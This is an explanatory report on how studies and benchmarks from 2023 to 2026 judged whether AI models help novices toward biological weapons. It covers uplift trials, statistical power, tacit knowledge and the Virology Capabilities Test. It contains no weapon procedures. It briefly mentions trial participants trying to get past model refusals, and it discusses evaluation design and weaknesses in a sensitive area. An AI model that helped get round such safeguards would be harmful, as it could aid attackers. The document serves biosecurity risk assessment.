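# How AI model gains in 2025 changed expert judgments of biological weapons risk

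## What does it mean to say that an AI model gives biological uplift?

In biosecurity, the field that works to prevent deliberate and accidental outbreaks of disease, "uplift" means how much better a person performs with an AI model than with the internet alone. The worry is that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. In 2023 and 2024, the main studies found little sign of uplift. In *The operational risks of AI in large-scale biological attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of researchers play the attackers and reported that the language models of the day did not measurably change the risk.

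By 2025, several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, could no longer rule out that their new models would help novices develop weapons, so they released them with extra safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts. A developer can say it "cannot rule out" this risk because its testing was limited, without having shown that any novice would get further with the model than without it.

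### The comparison with the internet

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as how much more able a non-expert is to plan or carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack with the model than with public tools alone. A harmful answer is not enough to show uplift, because papers, protocols and discussions of dangerous biology were online well before language models, and the model may only be repeating them.

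A model that answers more questions correctly can give less uplift, as an invented example shows. Suppose a test has ten questions about why a laboratory procedure failed, and a model answers nine of them correctly. Twenty novices take the test with a search engine and average six right answers. Another twenty use both the search engine and the model, and they also average six, so the model's uplift is zero. Perhaps the six were easy to look up, and on the rest the novices did not know what to ask the model or did not believe its answers. Suppose a weaker model can answer only three of the ten, but those three answers cannot be found by searching. If the novices ask this model and trust it, their average rises from six to nine.

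Studies express such a gain in two ways. If *p* is the success rate with the internet alone and *q* is the rate with the model added, the absolute uplift is *q* − *p* and the relative uplift is *q*/*p*. The two measures can give different impressions. A rise from 1% to 4% is a fourfold increase but adds only three successes per hundred attempts, while a rise from 60% to 80% is a 1.33-fold increase and adds twenty. The baseline also depends on the user. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, points out that states and well-resourced groups may gain little in relative terms because they start from a high level, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in their hands.

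Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, found a gap between knowledge and uplift in their pre-release study. Plans that participants wrote with the model sometimes received expert-level ratings for instruction. But when the researchers compared those plans with plans from people who had only public tools, they confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain.

Organizations use the word "uplift" in different ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Security Institute ties it to harmful tasks, and OpenAI has sometimes used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human user.

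Studies also differ in whom they count as a "novice", so a result for one study's novices may not hold for another's. The term generally means a person with little or no hands-on biology experience. For biology, Gupta and colleagues required at least one completed college course in a relevant life science and excluded anyone who had finished a biology degree. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited people from fields such as English and philosophy, some of whom might not have met that requirement, along with science and engineering students who could program. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, accepted people with up to two weeks of practice in the relevant laboratory techniques, and half of their participants came from biological fields.

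### From an idea to a weapon

Making and using a biological weapon requires planning, acquiring materials, doing laboratory work and releasing the agent. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) divides this process into five stages, from ideation to release.

A model's text can help with nearly all of the planning, which consists of reading, choosing and writing. It can help with only part of the acquisition, because it can explain what the work requires but cannot supply regulated materials or an equipped laboratory. In the laboratory, text can describe a method and suggest why an attempt failed, but someone still has to carry out the method. A person can also plan part of the release on paper, but the release depends on every earlier stage having worked.

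People disagree about how reassuring the physical stages are. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) report virologists' view that suitable laboratories are expensive to assemble and hard to acquire unnoticed. They also give the counterargument that many people already have access to such laboratories.

### Tacit knowledge

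Much of what a skilled biologist knows is never written down. The argument over AI and biological weapons depends more on this tacit knowledge than on anything else. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) describes two rather different kinds. One is skill that is hard to put into words, such as recognising the subtle visual cues that show when a reaction is ready. The other is received wisdom, the parts of a protocol that everyone in the laboratory knows and nobody has bothered to record.

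Received wisdom can be put into words, so a model trained on enough papers and forum posts could provide the same advice as a colleague, such as "let it warm up first, or it won't dissolve". The somatic part of tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as a steady hand with a pipette or the habit of working without contaminating a sample. A model can describe the movements, but people acquire the skill by practice.

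Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, thinks that this division still makes the problem look too easy. She argues that some personal skill is unconscious and passes on only through long work side by side, and that some know-how belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Her chief example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. The plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan received extensive protocols and samples from the institute that had designed the weapon, but still needed five years to produce it. Adapting the protocol to the site took three years of experiment, and the plant's staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them. She adds that a novice who receives faulty advice from a model has no way to spot the error.

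The Soviet case is strong evidence that written instructions are not enough for industrial production. It bears less directly on a small group working today with standard kits, which, as Anthropic observes, have lowered some of the material barriers. As early as 2014, Revill and Jefferson's *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime* argued that information and communications technology had eroded parts of tacit knowledge. Ho and Berg doubt that the somatic part deserves its special place in the argument, since expert virologists do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles. The disagreement is largely about how much of the difficulty at the bench a good adviser could talk someone through.

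### Four kinds of evidence

The cheapest way to study a model is to ask it questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, which researchers can run on every new model to compare scores over time. They often also give the questions to human specialists, whose score serves as an expert baseline. The benchmark that changed opinion most in 2025 was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), on which OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists. But benchmarks don't involve novices. Hong and colleagues note that experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know how to frame a question or recognise a bad answer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, accordingly treats the VCT as a measure of virology knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Ho and Berg therefore consider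 a high score ambiguous but a low score reassuring, because a model that lacks the knowledge can hardly pass it on.

In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model for dangerous behaviour however they see fit. They can follow up a half-answer, which a fixed test cannot do, and they may find problems nobody had thought to test for. The results show that a particular model gave certain help to the specialists who tested it. Gupta and colleagues stress that such findings do not show whether non-experts in general would do better with the model than without it. The same caution applies to *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argues from examples that models can already guide motivated users. RAND called its 2024 exercise a red-team study, but it was a trial, because some teams had a model and others had only the internet.

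A written uplift trial directly compares people who have only the internet with people who also have a model. Participants answer questions or draft a plan, and experts grade the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. In Anthropic's version, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon. Trials can also separate the help a model gives in writing a plan from scratch from the help it gives in improving an existing one. Gupta and colleagues call these generative and revisionist uplift. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting benchmark evaluations, says such trials can be closer to the real risk than benchmarks and harder, since models already score near the maximum on many benchmarks. It gives only preliminary guidance on human trials.

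Written trials grade documents, and a grader may give a high score for the wrong reasons. In OpenAI's trial, people with GPT-4 submitted longer answers with more relevant details. OpenAI could not tell whether they had found more information or only written more of it down, because people who search the web do not record everything they find. A plan that scores well may also fail once someone starts the hands-on work.

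The remaining kind of evidence comes from the wet lab, a laboratory where people handle living or chemical material. In a wet-lab trial, participants carry out the procedures and researchers check whether the cells grew. Only these trials test somatic skill. They are slow and expensive, and law and safety limit them to benign proxy tasks, which are harmless procedures that resemble the worrying ones. Ho and Berg expect errors in both directions. A trial may overstate uplift because the proxy is too simple or because the laboratory comes with equipment that a real attacker would have to obtain. It may also understate uplift because it is too short, with participants less determined than a real attacker.

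Uplift trials can also be too small or too easy. Anthropic ran a pilot in 2024 with eight people and basic protocols and saw no uplift, but everyone did well, including those who had only the internet. If the comparison group succeeds without a model, a model has no room to improve the results, and the trial provides almost no evidence about harder work.

The four kinds of evidence therefore measure different things, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written and laboratory studies. A fourfold gain in a written study and a negligible gain in a laboratory study could both be correct.

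### Three generations of model

The tests changed, and so did the models. A GPT-4-class model, the general language model of 2023 to mid-2024, starts writing its answer immediately. In January 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 without web browsing or other tools, for security reasons, and acknowledged that tools might have made it noticeably more useful.

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, work through many intermediate steps before they answer. This suits troubleshooting, which involves listing the possible causes of a failure and checking each against what the user has seen. Some of these models can also read images, so a user can upload a photograph of a cell culture instead of describing it.

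Browsing models search and read web pages while they work on a task, and agents carry out many such actions in sequence. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, describes ChatGPT Agent as a system that navigates websites, does multi-step research, runs code and writes reports. The categories overlap, since a reasoning model can also browse. Browsing complicates the comparison with the internet, because the model reads the same pages that the comparison group could have read. Much of its uplift therefore has to come from finding the right page, discarding the wrong ones and combining the information.

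Trial results lag behind new models. RAND's January 2024 report covered models from summer 2023, and the February 2026 laboratory results come from people who used models from summer 2025.

### Timeline, January 2024 to February 2026

- January 2024: RAND publishes its final report, which Walsh (2024) soon disputes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.
- 31 January 2024: OpenAI reports that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift", too small to be statistically significant.
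- April 2025: SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety release the VCT.
- May 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, its safeguards for models that may significantly help people with basic technical training obtain mass-casualty weapons.
- June 2025: OpenAI expects some successors of o3 to reach its high-risk level for biology, Fortune (2025) reports.
- 26 June to 22 August 2025: the research group Active Site runs a laboratory trial with 153 novices.
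- July 2025: OpenAI treats ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology, its threshold for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat.
- August 2025: Google DeepMind releases Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, its first model to set off the company's early warning for chemical and biological risk.
- December 2025: *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with o1, too small for a significant result.
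- February 2026: the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence of real-world uplift mixed.
- February 2026: Zhang and colleagues find novices with models 4.16 times as accurate on written and computer-based biology tasks as novices without them.
- 18 February 2026: Hong and colleagues publish the Active Site results, in which 5.2% of novices with models and 6.6% of those without completed the core laboratory sequence.

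## Why did experts judge that GPT-4-class models added little risk?

The view in 2023 and 2024 that GPT-4-class models added little risk rested mainly on a few trials that compared people using a chatbot with people who had only the internet. The chatbot users either did no better or did better by a margin small enough to be due to chance. Past attacks also supported this view, since few attackers had ever used the dangerous information already online.

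Two papers from June 2023 had set out the worry. Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* argued that only a small number of people could cause large-scale biological harm, and that language models might increase that number by making existing knowledge easier to use. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, by Soice, Rocha and colleagues, described a test of this idea. In an MIT course, three groups of three or four people without a scientific background spent an hour asking GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bard and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate viruses, pointed to published methods and suggested ways to get the work done.

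Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists had credibly identified pandemic agents, language models would make those agents widely accessible, "even to people with little or no laboratory training". They conceded that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process, but thought this was mostly because the public knew little about which viruses would cause a pandemic.

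The exercise was weak evidence of uplift. Soice and colleagues called it a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous experiment. No group worked without chatbots, so nobody knows how far the students would have got in an hour with a search engine. No expert graded a finished plan, and the article relies on what the groups reported at the end of the class.

### Adding the comparison with the internet

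Mouton and colleagues at RAND made the missing comparison between attack planning with and without a language model. Their main analysis covered twelve teams of three researchers, who played attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed language models. The teams had seven weeks to write an operational plan, and each member could work at most 80 hours.

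Four specialists in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), discussed their disagreements and then scored them again. If *B* is a plan's score for biology and *O* its score for operations, its viability score is the geometric mean:

*V* = √(*B* × *O*)

This formula penalises lopsided plans. A plan that scores 9 for operations and 1 for biology gets a 3, where an ordinary average would give it a 5. RAND chose the formula because an attack fails if either the operations or the biology fails.

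Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52 and teams with a model averaged 3.30, and no plan came close to a satisfactory score. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Teams with one of the models scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored 0.56 lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

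RAND also ran three extra teams, and their results suggest that a team's members mattered more than its tools. Two teams had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. They had access to a model but scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the worst results of the exercise. The third team was very skilled with language models but had no background in biology or operations. It scored 5.24, the best result. Mouton and colleagues attributed this to careful reading of the scientific literature rather than to the model. The score is also somewhat inflated, because only four judges assessed that plan and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

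Meta ran a shorter trial before it released Llama 3, which anyone can download. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Some teams had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience. The teams with Llama 3 had a version that could search the web, read PDFs, run code and draw on hundreds of scientific papers that Meta had loaded in advance. Experts scored the plans for scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and chance of success.

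Meta found "no significant uplift", both overall and when it analyzed the larger and smaller models and the biological and chemical scenarios separately. It judged that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of contributing to biological or chemical attacks. The web search makes this result more informative than a test of a chatbot alone. Meta carried out a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a trial needs, and considered its sample sufficient. But it reported neither the number of teams nor the size of the difference, although it reported 62 volunteers for a similar trial on hacking. People outside the company therefore cannot tell how small an effect the trial could have detected.

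### What "not statistically significant" meant

OpenAI's GPT-4 trial of January 2024 is the best example of what a statement about statistical significance can leave out, because OpenAI published both its effect sizes and its rule for significance. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts used a research version that answered dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version.

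Each participant worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage from ideation to release, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and the marking scheme. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 marked each answer out of 10 for accuracy (whether it had the key steps), completeness (whether it had the details needed to carry out those steps) and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard the participants found it.

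With GPT-4, experts' scores rose by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness, while students' scores rose by 0.25 and 0.41. GPT-4 did not save time, and answers scored low for innovation with or without it. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts with only the internet. OpenAI advised against giving much weight to comparisons between the groups because the students were older and better educated than it had intended.

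OpenAI called none of these gains statistically significant. For each measure, task and group, it had run a one-sided t-test of whether the average with GPT-4 was higher by more than chance would explain. At the usual threshold of 0.05, 50 tests of a model that gave no help would produce two or three false positives on average. OpenAI therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Five measures on five tasks in two groups would make 50 tests, and the threshold for each would fall to 0.001.

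The result depended on this choice. According to a footnote in OpenAI's report, the difference would have been statistically significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy, which would have required no correction. The same data could therefore have led to the headline that GPT-4 significantly improves people's answers about biological threats. That headline would also have been open to criticism, because a researcher who picks the most favourable measure after seeing the results can find an effect almost anywhere. The usual remedy is to name one main measure in advance.

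The correction also made it much easier to miss a real effect. Suppose GPT-4 raised scores by half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). With 25 people in each group, a one-sided test at the usual threshold would detect this only about half the time. At a threshold of 0.001, it would do so less than one time in ten. OpenAI acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects.

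How participants used GPT-4 may have further reduced the measured effect. Some who had access to the model never used it, but their scores still counted towards the GPT-4 average. Students also lost time trying to get past its refusals. OpenAI defended letting participants choose whether to use the model, since a real attacker might also ignore a useful tool. But the trial therefore measured the benefit of having access to GPT-4, not of using it well.

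RAND's trial had the same difficulty, and far fewer data points. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the model could have made plans noticeably worse or noticeably better. Mouton and colleagues said their trial could detect a change of about 1 point, but even a true effect of that size would have reached statistical significance only about half the time. They estimated that detecting a difference as small as 0.22 points would take a sample ten times as large.

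Statistical rules of this kind are meant to stop scientists from reporting effects that aren't real. But in a safety test, missing a real danger may do far more harm than raising a false alarm. OpenAI made this point about its own trial, which it had designed as a "tripwire" to warn of dangerous models. A test that responds only to very large effects gives that warning late.

### From "no effect found" to "safe"

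In 2024, solid evidence supported only the claim that trials had found no significant effect. People can easily go from that claim to saying that the effect is small, and then to saying that the models are safe, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

To show that an effect is small, a trial has to rule out a large one, and RAND's trial partly did so. Even at the top of its confidence interval, the average plan's score would have risen only from about 3.5 to 4.3, which still means a plan with multiple flaws. This is somewhat reassuring about the models of summer 2023, at least when used by researchers like RAND's.

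OpenAI's result is harder to call small, because nobody had established how large an increase would be dangerous. An average gain of 0.88 points could mean that everyone's answers improved slightly or that a few people's improved a lot, which would be more concerning. To check, OpenAI counted the participants who scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy. On almost every task, more people reached that level with GPT-4 than without it, but again the differences were not statistically significant.

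Calling a model safe is a much broader claim, because safety also depends on whether the model's safeguards hold. One of the two models RAND tested refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to searching the web. The other gave more information, but its users had to check its answers and received them in small pieces. RAND did not test any model without safeguards, so its result reflects both the models' knowledge and the effect of their safeguards.

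Anthropic tested Claude 3 with and without safeguards in a trial described in its *Claude 3 Model Card*. People who used the model without safeguards answered harmful biological questions slightly more accurately, and faster, than people who had only internet search. People who used it with safeguards showed no change in accuracy or speed. The card does not report how many people took part or whether the gain was significant, but the pattern suggests that the safeguarded model gave no advantage partly because of its refusals.

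Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the "capability frontier" of the models of summer 2023. Twelve plans are limited evidence for that conclusion, and they also wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". They said they had not measured how far beyond the frontier such planning lay, so the next generation of models might already be able to help.

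### How developers rated their models

Developers had to make release decisions from this uncertain evidence. Anthropic placed Claude 3 at ASL-2, the level below the stricter ASL-3. It had tested a version of Opus, the largest Claude 3 model, that was less likely to refuse, and had set two warning signs in advance. The first was people below expert level answering advanced weapons questions more than 25% more accurately with the model than with Google alone. The second was a 25% improvement over the older Claude 2.1 on either of two sets of biological questions.

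Anthropic had set these limits low so that crossing one would trigger a closer review by experts, but would not in itself prove danger. Claude 3 crossed neither, which counted as a rule-out under the company's policy. But Opus did worse than its predecessor on some tests of biological design, so Anthropic suspected that its testing had not drawn out everything the model could do. The company warned that its results "do not comprehensively rule out risk".

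On OpenAI's risk scale, a model rated high could not be released until safeguards lowered its rating to medium. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) rated GPT-4o low for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI had run another trial with experts and novices, comparing the internet with GPT-4o and with a version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse. It had also tested the model on questions about tacit knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. GPT-4o scored 69% when OpenAI asked each question ten times and counted the most common answer. The card does not give a human score for the same questions, so the 69% alone could not show whether the model did better or worse than experts.

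A month later, OpenAI rated its reasoning model o1 medium for the same group of weapons, its first medium rating in that category. Firstpost's *OpenAI's o1 model aka Strawberry can create bioweapons* (2024) reported that this was the highest level the company had ever given, but GPT-4o had already reached medium for its ability to persuade people.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) quotes OpenAI's explanation for the rating. OpenAI accepted that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but considered the risk limited because o1 gave experts no new knowledge and novices would need hands-on skills "that the models cannot replace". OpenAI based the point about novices on a view of tacit knowledge, not on watching novices try to do the work with a model's help. Anthropic's small laboratory pilot of the same year could not settle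 the question.

### The case that did not depend on the trials

In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues at the AI company Cohere, Stanford, MIT and other institutions reviewed the evidence and concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat". They criticized the studies on both sides, because Soice and colleagues had not compared AI with the internet, Anthropic had left out important details of its method, and the trials were small.

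The studies were also not fully independent. Gryphon Scientific wrote and graded OpenAI's tasks, and two of RAND's eight judges came from the same firm. If its specialists were wrong about what makes a plan dangerous, the error could have affected both results.

Peppin and colleagues sometimes found these studies more reassuring than their own criticisms justified. They summarized the comparisons with the internet as showing a non-significant increase in risk, although RAND had found a slight decrease and Anthropic had not reported whether its increase was significant. A non-significant result from a trial with low statistical power does not rule out that the model helps.

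Their better argument was about the stages after planning. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access to materials this work requires. They knew of no experiment linking better information from a language model to success at these later stages. In January 2024, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology had likewise concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk, because they offered nothing that wasn't already on the internet.

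OpenAI had reached a similar view while preparing its trial. Its staff were surprised by how easily they could find step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips online. Yet Mouton and colleagues counted only 36 biological attacks in a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and the median number of deaths in those 36 was zero. Information was easy to find but few people had managed to use it, so something else was probably holding attackers back.

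This reasoning would hold even if every trial had been too small, but it assumes that a model provides the same kind of help as a web page. A reader can get a method from a page, but not suggestions about why a particular attempt failed. Peppin and colleagues mentioned that models might help with laboratory troubleshooting, but found few studies of it. They recommended research on the whole path from idea to attack, and wrote that dismissing the potential for AI to increase biological risk "would be irresponsible".

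The people who ran the trials also thought later models might add more risk. OpenAI thought it possible that "future systems could provide sizable benefits to malicious actors". Mouton and colleagues at RAND wrote that, given the speed of AI's development, it was "prudent to monitor future developments". Anthropic quoted that advice in September 2025, after people using its Claude 4 models had written much better plans than people with only the internet, and described its findings as an important update to RAND's.

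## How did AI models come to outscore virologists at laboratory troubleshooting?

The trials of 2023 and 2024 revealed little about whether a model could help someone work out why an experiment failed, and OpenAI's troubleshooting test of GPT-4o had no human score for comparison. In April 2025, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) provided scores for both models and expert virologists. The virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test.

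### How SecureBio built the test

SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, developed the VCT with the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* also lists MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC as partners. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in *Latest from the FMF* that it supported the work through its AI Safety Fund.

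SecureBio wanted to measure the help that a virologist would normally get from a more experienced colleague. Seth Donoughe, one of its scientists, told Chow that a typical question gives the virus, the type of cell it is growing in, the conditions, the time elapsed and some information about what has gone wrong. The person or model then has to work out the most likely problem. About two-thirds of the questions include a picture, since virologists often judge an experiment by looking at it.

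SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that the team recruited virologists by email and at a conference of the American Society for Virology. They had at least one year of graduate-level research experience and almost six on average. They submitted more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, with neither side knowing the other's identity. SecureBio counts 68 contributors, but AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) counts 57.

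In the last step, people without expertise tried to answer the questions with a web search, and SecureBio discarded the questions they could answer. This left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with only text. The filter matters because uplift excludes anything a search engine could have supplied. The images include original micrographs (photographs taken through a microscope), so they are less likely to be in a model's training data. SecureBio shares the questions with safety teams, regulators and academic researchers who work on AI and biology.

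The test covers virology methods that have both beneficial and harmful uses, and some closely related methods. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. The remaining techniques are standard ones that researchers use every day.

To get an expert baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions in the specialties they had named. None had helped write or review the questions they answered. According to Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at SecureBio, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and their own colleagues.

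### All-or-nothing scoring

The experts' score of 22.1% is better than it looks because the VCT uses a format called multiple response. Each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, any number of which may be true, and an answer counts only if it includes every true statement and no false one. Guessing would therefore score less than the 25% it gets on an ordinary quiz with four options.

Here is an invented example from baking. A baker leaves dough to rise overnight in a kitchen that is much warmer than usual. By morning the dough has collapsed, smells sour and spreads flat on the table. Which of these statements are true?

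- The dough has probably risen for too long.
- The yeast was probably dead from the start.
- More yeast would solve the problem next time.
- A shorter rise at the same temperature would probably help.
- The next batch would probably do better in the refrigerator overnight.

The first, fourth and fifth statements are true. Someone who ticks only the first and fourth gets no credit, although they judged four of the five statements correctly. Someone who ticks all three true statements and also the one about more yeast gets no credit either.

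A question with five statements, each of which can be ticked or left blank, has 2⁵ = 32 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time. The experts' 22.1% is about seven times that rate. The chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 16 with four statements and 1 in 1,024 with ten. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with only the internet averaged about 5%, close to the guessing rate for the shortest questions, which suggests that the filter against web search worked.

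This scoring also makes differences look larger. Suppose that every question had five statements and that someone judged each statement correctly with probability *r*, independently of the others. Their chance of getting the whole question right would be:

*P* = *r*⁵

In a simplified model, someone who judges 74% of the statements correctly gets about 22% of the questions right, which is the experts' average. Someone who judges 85% correctly gets about 44% right, roughly o3's score. The real figures will differ, because the number of statements varies and mistakes within a question tend to go together. Still, o3's doubled score does not mean it knows twice as much as the experts. The doubling matters most when a single mistake ruins an experiment. When a researcher can try several fixes in turn, a partly correct answer may be nearly as useful as a complete one, and the smaller difference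 between 74% and 85% is the better guide.

### What it means that o3 beat 94% of the virologists

The 94% is the share of virologists whom o3 outscored. SecureBio compared each virologist's score on their own set of questions with o3's score on the same set. For example, if a virologist who specialises in one family of viruses got 5 of 20 questions about it right and o3 got 9 of the same 20 right, o3 would have outscored that virologist.

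This comparison is fairer than the headline scores, which set o3's 43.8% on the whole test against the experts' 22.1% on only the parts they knew best. It also answers the objection that a model with broad knowledge will beat specialists tested outside their field, because the virologists were tested within theirs.

But the figure doesn't measure the size of o3's lead, since a lead of one question counts the same as a lead of ten. Each person's set of questions is also much smaller than the full test, so luck affects an individual score more than it affects the average. And o3 was compared with people working alone. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a March 2025 grant for a separate comparison with groups of experts.

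Other models also outscored most of the experts. According to SecureBio, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and ranked in the 81st percentile of the experts, and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% and ranked in the 75th. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52* reported that all but one of the leading models outperformed the human experts.

### The lead began in 2024

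SecureBio found that the first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a GPT-4-class model that Google released in February 2024, weeks after RAND and OpenAI had published their reassuring trials. AI Frontiers reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro outscored 67% of the experts and that GPT-4o, also a GPT-4-class model, outscored 53%. The result therefore did not depend on reasoning models, which had arrived only a few months before it.

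Part of what changed in 2025 was therefore the measurement. Models had had some of the ability for a year, but nobody had a test that could compare it with a human score. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that developers should test models more rigorously before releasing them. The people best placed to notice the ability were also not using the models. SecureBio asked some of its virologists whether they used language models in their work, and all said no, although almost all expected that a model that matched them on such problems would make them much more productive.

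The models also improved. GPT-4o scored barely above the median expert, while o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, outscored 89% of the experts. Newer models without extended reasoning did better too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 26.9% to 33.6% between its June and October 2024 versions, Chow reports, and a preview of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 beat GPT-4o by almost 10 percentage points.

SecureBio attributes the models' success to their ability to draw on more knowledge than any one virologist has. Its first-person account describes troubleshooting during a PhD by showing pictures of cells or gels to several colleagues, each of whom had spent between two and twenty years on variations of one technique. Language models are trained on the fragments of this knowledge that people left in papers, online forums and patents, and can combine them. SecureBio compares the effect to "the wisdom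 of the crowd".

The scoring may have favoured this kind of knowledge. Each answer in the key records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual experts were worse at identifying that consensus than SecureBio had expected. A model trained on the writing of thousands of scientists might be unusually good at it. This is SecureBio's interpretation, which it did not test separately, but it fits the results. It also suggests that much of the supposedly tacit knowledge in virology was received wisdom that someone had already written down.

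### Scores up to July 2026

Models have continued to improve on the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first to outscore every expert who had taken it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also outscored them all, with 52.0%, when SecureBio tested it before its release in April 2026. The next OpenAI model scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

Anthropic runs the VCT itself. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports scores of 59% for that model, 56% for Claude Mythos 5 and 47% for Claude Opus 4.8. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the safety tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists scores for two earlier models: 57.4% for Mythos Preview and 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

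| Date of release or test | Model | VCT score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.9% | Chow |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | 33.6% | SecureBio |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | SecureBio |
| April 2025 | o3 | 43.8% | SecureBio |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | *Section 2* |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | *Section 2* |
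| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | SecureBio |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 59% | Anthropic |

The trend is clear, but small differences between companies' scores mean little because the tests are run differently. Anthropic tests several versions of each model, including one without safeguards, and reports the highest score among them. SecureBio tests one version and averages at least ten runs. Anthropic also describes its test as virology questions "that include images", so it may not have used the text-only questions.

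Refusals can also make a model's test score understate its ability. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that some newer models score lower than older ones on biology tests because their developers have trained them to refuse risky questions. This did not affect GPT-5.5's result on the VCT, where SecureBio saw no refusals.

### Why the VCT tells more than LAB-Bench or WMDP

By mid-2025, the three public biology benchmarks that developers reported most often were the VCT, parts of LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, and parts of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Ho and Berg, who study AI trends at Epoch AI, judged the VCT substantially more informative about biological risk than the other two.

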